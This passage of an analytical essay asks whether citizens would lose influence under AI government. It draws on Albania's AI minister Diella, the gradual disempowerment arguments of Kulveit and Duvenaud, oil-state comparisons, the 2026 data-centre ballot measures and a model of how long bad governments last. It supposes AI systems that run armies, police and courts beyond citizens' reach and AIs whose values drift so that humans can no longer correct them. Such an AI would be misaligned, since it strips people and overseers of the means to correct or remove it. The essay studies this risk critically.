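Albania offers a real case of AI in government, though a much smaller one than its publicity suggests. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would join his cabinet as minister for public procurement and make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had previously been a virtual assistant that helped people use the state's online services. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician remained in charge. Rama said that decisions on contracts would move to Diella step by step, but in its first months there was no public evidence that it had awarded any. In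 December 2025, a court placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Diella is therefore not yet evidence about algocracy, but it does show that even an AI that can't be corrupted depends on the people who build it.

### The best case

In the best case, nobody steers the AI, its rules make sense to people, and life is at least as comfortable as before. What people would still lose depends on what makes a life go well.

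For a hedonist, the losses would be small and would mostly fall on people in the first generation under an AI government who had enjoyed politics. Others of that generation might be happier without politics.

On desire theories, the answer depends on what people want and how much they want it. Many people told the Collective Intelligence Project that AI should never make the rules for everyone. If they meant it, even an excellent AI government would deny them something they wanted. But some philosophers think that only desires about your own life affect your welfare. In Derek Parfit's example, you meet a stranger on a train and hope she recovers from her illness. It seems odd to say that your life goes better if she does and you never hear of it. The wish that humans write the laws may be partly like this. The wish to help write them is about your own life, but people born later might have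 neither wish.

An objective list theory implies the most widespread loss if the list includes self-government or freedom from domination. Everyone would lose freedom from domination, including people like Amy, the pet groomer who never thinks about politics. A good AI couldn't restore that freedom by governing better, but it could give people more of the other things on the list. If better clinics saved a woman's baby, it is hard to believe that losing the vote would leave her worse off overall.

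On a hybrid theory, the clearest loser is Bob, who wanted to be governor. He is healthy and has plenty of money, so better policy does little for him, and the career he cared about no longer exists. The AI might let him run the town council, with real power over the bridge and the toll. He would get back part of what he lost, for as long as the AI allowed it.

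## How AI could remove citizens' hold over governments

According to P4, AI government would take away no more than the little influence people have now. But voters as a group seem to have some influence, even if nobody has measured how much. They could lose it even if elections continued. Some writers on AI think that votes count largely because governments need voters for other things, and that AI could end that need.

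### Why losers leave office

Suppose a president loses an election and decides to stay. He needs soldiers to guard his palace, clerks to collect taxes and lorry drivers to feed the capital. If enough of them stay at home, he loses power. Knowing this, he will probably leave without a fight. Now suppose AI systems do all three jobs. After the same defeat, he needs only the systems and whoever controls them.

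States have needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence has probably done more than elections to keep governments on people's side. A government that wanted a productive economy and a willing army had good reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Even a dictator needs human guards, who can refuse to shoot, so it is dangerous for him to enrage the families they come from.

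AI could replace people in each of these roles. If AI systems produce most of a country's wealth, its government can fund itself by taxing their profits, and it loses little money when its citizens are ill or poorly educated. Automated police don't refuse orders, and with good enough surveillance, a government could stop a protest before it started.

Citizens could lose their hold over governments without anyone planning it. Officials adopt AI because it is cheaper and doesn't take bribes, and governments adopt it because their rivals do. Elections could carry on as before, but the winners would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and they would face fewer consequences for ignoring voters. For a while, people might notice only less crime and better public services.

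David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, put the argument more bluntly in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He said Western states had treated people well for two or three centuries "because they've needed us," and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects that every party that wins office will face the same competition from other countries, not that one party will seize power for good. He thinks candidates will promise to save jobs or keep humans in charge and then find that they can't, so voters will never get the policy they keep voting for.

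Duvenaud also thinks governments will have a new reason to restrict protest. Most people now have jobs to go to and can't block roads all day, but a state might not survive if 30 or 40% of its people had nothing else to do. Wiblin pointed out the tension in saying that people would lose their power yet be able to make more trouble than ever. Duvenaud replied that the trouble would provoke the crackdown. Governments also let people move about freely because they need workers to get to their jobs, and that reason would disappear too.

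Transfers would support people but further weaken their hold over the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on state payments no longer have any economic power over the state, while the state has gained some over them. Duvenaud compares the recipients to baby birds in a nest, where any food one gets is food the others don't. People might then want their neighbours to have less of a voice, though he concedes that they could also join forces to demand more for everyone.

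People could lose their hold on governments even if they kept their jobs. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* points out that lorry drivers can bring a country to a halt by going on strike, whereas nothing would happen if every podcaster in the world did so. If AI takes over the factories and lorries, and people move into work like fitness coaching and craft brewing, they may be well paid but unable to put pressure on the government by striking. On this account, a group has power if it can hurt the state, by fighting or refusing to work, and if its members can coordinate. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were too poor and scattered to act together. Soviet workers could read and had telephones, but the state's spying and censorship made it hard for them to organise.

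AI could make coordination harder as well. Watching a whole population used to take huge numbers of informants and analysts, so governments could watch only some people closely. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* cites an index from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in which at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance in 2019.

It is hard to tell how much good government depends on governments needing their citizens. Enslaved Americans did essential work and had no rights, and Swiss women worked, paid taxes and raised soldiers for generations before they could vote. So being needed isn't enough to secure rights. It is also unclear whether a group has to be needed for its votes to influence the government. Brazil's state governments needed poor mothers no more in 1998 than in 1994, but they spent more on those mothers' health once machines counted their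 votes.

Pensioners also don't fit well with the idea that people have political power because the state needs them. They are among the most powerful voters in rich countries, although they do little paid work and wouldn't be much use in a war. The most likely explanation is that votes give power even to people the state doesn't need, as long as workers and soldiers accept the results. If so, a group's power can depend on the state needing other people who respect elections, and an AI economy could end that need. No state has ever been able to do without people altogether, so the evidence has to come from states that need them less than usual.

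### States that live on oil

The closest examples are rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that advanced AI will be more like oil than like the plough or the steam engine. It takes a lot of capital to produce, a few companies and governments will probably control it, and whoever controls it can get rich without employing many people. They expect governments funded by AI to have little reason to pay for schools, because schools would no longer produce taxpayers. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but that wouldn't help if nobody with money had a reason to fund the school.

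They suggest tracking the share of rich countries' government revenue that comes from AI and the companies that use it. In 2022, the average OECD government got 11.5% of its revenue from taxes on companies. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If the share from AI rises towards those levels, governments will have begun to depend less on their people.

Political scientists disagree about how oil affects government. In a review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Petroleum is also associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in some poor and middle-income countries.

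In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed each country over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no systematic tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to depend on oil or minerals. Earlier studies mostly compared countries with one another, which can make oil look like the cause of a difference that is much older. Suppose an invented country, Arland, was a dictatorship for centuries before anyone drilled a well there, while its neighbour is a democracy with no oil. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that oil made Arland a dictatorship.

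Andersen and Ross replied to them, and the dispute may be partly about timing. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poor countries until governments nationalised the industry, mostly in the 1970s. A study that begins in 1800 therefore includes many decades in which oil gave rulers little money of their own. Researchers also measure democracy in different ways, and oil could make a country somewhat less democratic without changing whether it counts as a democracy.

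Ross's finding is about dictatorships surviving, not democracies collapsing. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it discovered oil. It put the money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian. If AI revenue works like oil revenue, the established democracies where much of it will arrive may cope better than most oil states did.

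The comparison with oil is also too gloomy because oil money often goes straight to a government that owns the wells, whereas AI profits may go to several competing companies. A government that wants a share has to tax those companies, and it might find voters useful allies against companies that powerful. But the companies could also become rich enough to choose the government.

But oil states still need people much more than a fully automated state would. About 70% of Norway's public revenue comes from sources other than oil, much of it from people who work. Saudi Arabia and Oman have human soldiers and police. Oil also runs out, which gives their rulers a reason to educate people for other industries, as Saudi Arabia has been trying to do, while AI gives rulers no such reason.

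Oman is probably the best historical case for the little-influence argument. Under Sultan Qaboos, whom nobody could vote out, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and had also had one ruler since the 1970s, but its child deaths were still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, down from 263 in 1971.

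Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, think rulers build welfare states to buy people off when they face a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, Omanis had some collective influence even without a vote that mattered, and their children lived longer because of it. Drago and Laine doubt the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with excellent surveillance and armed drones, since such a government would have little to fear from its people.

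### Who would still have power?

The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) accepts much of this for ordinary citizens but doubts that everybody would lose control. People own capital, and if AIs do all the work without owning anything, all the income goes to people. Even if AIs earned wages, anyone could build more computers to run more AIs, and the competition might drive AI wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could tax any wages above that cost.

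The critic also questions how the people at the top would lose power. The leaders of the American and Chinese governments and of a few companies number only a few dozen. If their AIs were aligned, the AIs would warn them that they were about to lose control, and a group that small, whose members deal with one another repeatedly, ought to be able to agree on how to avoid it. The critic thinks everyone could still lose control even if AIs were honestly aligned, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

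Duvenaud answers with the example of English aristocrats, who owned the land, had the best political connections and could watch the Industrial Revolution happening, yet captured little of the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. Proponents of the little-influence argument use the same aristocrats to show that people can lose power and still live well, while Duvenaud uses them to show that owning everything at the start is poor protection. He thinks the danger would come after a long and comfortable period, when the machine economy had grown so much that land or energy became scarce. A government might then think it selfish for ten people to live on an acre that could be used to run millions of digital minds. Although he puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80%, he concedes that he has no decisive argument against the possibility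 that people keep a small income forever.

The critic seems right that leaders with honest AI advisers would be hard to push aside. But P4 is about ordinary citizens, and the critic agrees that governments would have less reason to look after people whose work they didn't need, and that power could end up with a few owners, executives and officials.

The critic also argues that if a problem arrives slowly, people have time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. This is a good reason to expect early mistakes to be fixable. It is less convincing for later ones, because the people who most wanted a change would have lost the usual means of getting it, and those who could make the change might be doing well without it.

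Proponents of the little-influence argument give their own reasons for expecting people to keep a share. They compare future humans to Neanderthals, whom we would probably protect and support if any were still alive. Rich countries spend up to about 30% of their income on welfare and about 0.1% on foreign aid, and a civilisation that spread across the universe could support trillions of people with a billionth of its resources. They also think AIs would not evolve into ruthless competitors as living things do, because AIs can copy themselves almost without error.

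These may be good reasons to expect charity. However, people who receive foreign aid have very little say in how much they get, and the amounts can fall sharply after an election in a country where they can't vote. Accurate copying would also preserve bad values as faithfully as good ones. If the AIs that ended up in charge cared slightly too little about people, there might be no later generation to correct them.

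### Forty votes out of forty-one

Other critics say that most people have already lost control and that AI hardly changes this. They argue that even a majority of citizens couldn't reliably make a company switch off a data centre, a large building full of the computers that AI runs on. Companies sometimes ignore the law, and a few people already have most of the power. The woman in the opening argument had no say in the spread of smartphones either.

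American voters tested part of this claim on 3 November 2026. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, lists 41 local measures on data centres in ten states that day, the largest wave of such votes on record. The industry lost 40 of them, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

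Some of the measures were binding. Five Ohio towns, including Granville and Urbana, banned all data centres, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. One community in Wisconsin now requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Several of the Illinois measures were only advisory, but officials noticed the results. Within a week, the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause on data centres until the middle of 2027, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026).

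The votes may have mattered in Congress too. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports a *Newsweek* analysis in which the lawmakers who had pushed hardest for data centres were the most likely to lose their seats. This is weak evidence that their support for data centres was the reason, because Democrats won both chambers that day and many Republicans might have lost regardless of their position on the issue. Lawmakers had also begun to act before the election. According to *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (News From The States, 2026), the House had overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the cost of their electricity, but members couldn't agree on what to do next.

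A vote also may not settle whether a data centre gets built. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters supported a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. Nine days later, Prologis, which was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there, sued the city. Prologis says that it has valid permits and has spent more than $42 million, and that the ban can't apply to a project the city has already approved. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data centre 5–0 despite residents' objections, because the developers had applied before the city tightened its rules. So the critics are right that even a large majority can't always stop a data centre. This limit is partly deliberate, though, since the same laws stop a majority from taking away a neighbour's bakery.

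A town that bans data centres can change where a company builds one but not whether AI develops. Most of the objections were about electricity bills, water and noise, so we can learn little from the results about what voters want from AI itself. Duvenaud would say that voters rarely get to decide anything their government considers vital, and he notes that nobody ever held a referendum on building nuclear weapons. It seems fair to predict that voters would have little say in a national race to build AI. Still, people do have some influence on technology. By acting together, they made it harder to build data centres near their homes, although hardly any of them could have changed a result alone.

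This influence depends on things that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken. Councillors in Edmond need votes to keep their jobs, and data centres need land and power in places where voters live. If residents no longer paid most of the taxes and a state government badly wanted revenue from AI, the state might overrule the towns. The votes are therefore good evidence that people have influence now, but much weaker evidence that they will keep it.

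### Fifty good years

How much citizens would lose depends on how long a harmful government stays in power. In an invented example, a government governs well for 50 years on average before it turns harmful, perhaps by starting a pointless war or no longer paying for clinics. If people can replace it with a good one after 4 years, then on average 4 of every 54 years are bad, or about 7%. If replacing it takes 40 years, 40 of every 90 years are bad, or about 44%.

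share of bad years = average bad spell ÷ (average good spell + average bad spell)

| Time needed to remove a harmful government | Share of bad years |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% |
| 8 years | 14% |
| 16 years | 24% |
| 40 years | 44% |

During the good years, the four countries would look the same. A survey in year 30 would show people equally satisfied and policy equally close to what they wanted, and the little-influence argument would seem equally convincing in each. The third row matters most for P4. Its voters take four times as long as those in the first row to remove a bad government, but they still have only about half as many bad years as people who have to wait 40 years.

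A government that stays in power for 40 years after turning harmful could do as well as one that people remove after 4, but only if it stayed good ten times as long, for 500 years on average. That may be possible for an AI, which doesn't grow old or have to hand power to a worse successor, and good engineers might make its aims very stable. But its makers, hackers or a bad update could change those aims, and people would have to hand over power without a 500-year record to check.

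Elected governments may go wrong more often than the example assumes, since voters sometimes choose the harmful government themselves. But if elected governments turned harmful after 5 years on average, ten times as often as the irremovable one, and voters removed them 4 years later, the share of bad years would still be 44%, the same as under the irremovable government.

An AI government might also be much better in its good years. Suppose a good year scores 70 out of 100 under elections and 80 under AI, and a bad year scores 20 under either. With the original figures, the elected government averages about 66 and the AI government about 53. The AI government's good years would have to score 103 for it to catch up. But if bad years scored 60 instead of 20, elections would average about 69 and the AI government about 71, so the AI government would be the better choice. Elections are therefore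 worth most as protection against disasters, such as China's famine.

### If nobody can undo it

The 40-year figure in the example assumes that a harmful AI government eventually falls. Kulveit and colleagues note that even the worst regimes in history relied on human beings, which gave people some influence and eventually brought down regimes that couldn't meet people's basic needs. They think a loss of human influence to AI could be "effectively irreversible," because people could no longer use strikes, taxes or armies to try to reverse it.

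If a government has the same chance of turning harmful every year and never falls once it does, an average of 57% of the first hundred years would be bad. Over the first two hundred years the average would be 75%, and it keeps rising towards 100% over longer periods. Most people alive when the AI took over might never see a bad year, and they could reasonably tell a survey they had lost nothing. Their grandchildren would be much more likely to say they had lost something.

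P4 might still hold if nearly every AI government stayed good for centuries, or if the bad ones were only slightly worse than ordinary politics. Otherwise, the difference between having a little collective influence and having none can be very large, even if it looks small in an average year. Making an early hand-over reversible, as Adelstein suggests, would avoid much of this loss, since people could take power back while they still knew how to use it. But a law that lets citizens dismiss the AI helps only if somebody other than the AI can enforce it. If AI systems also run the courts, the police and the power stations, citizens are in the same position as the voters whose president decided to stay in office.
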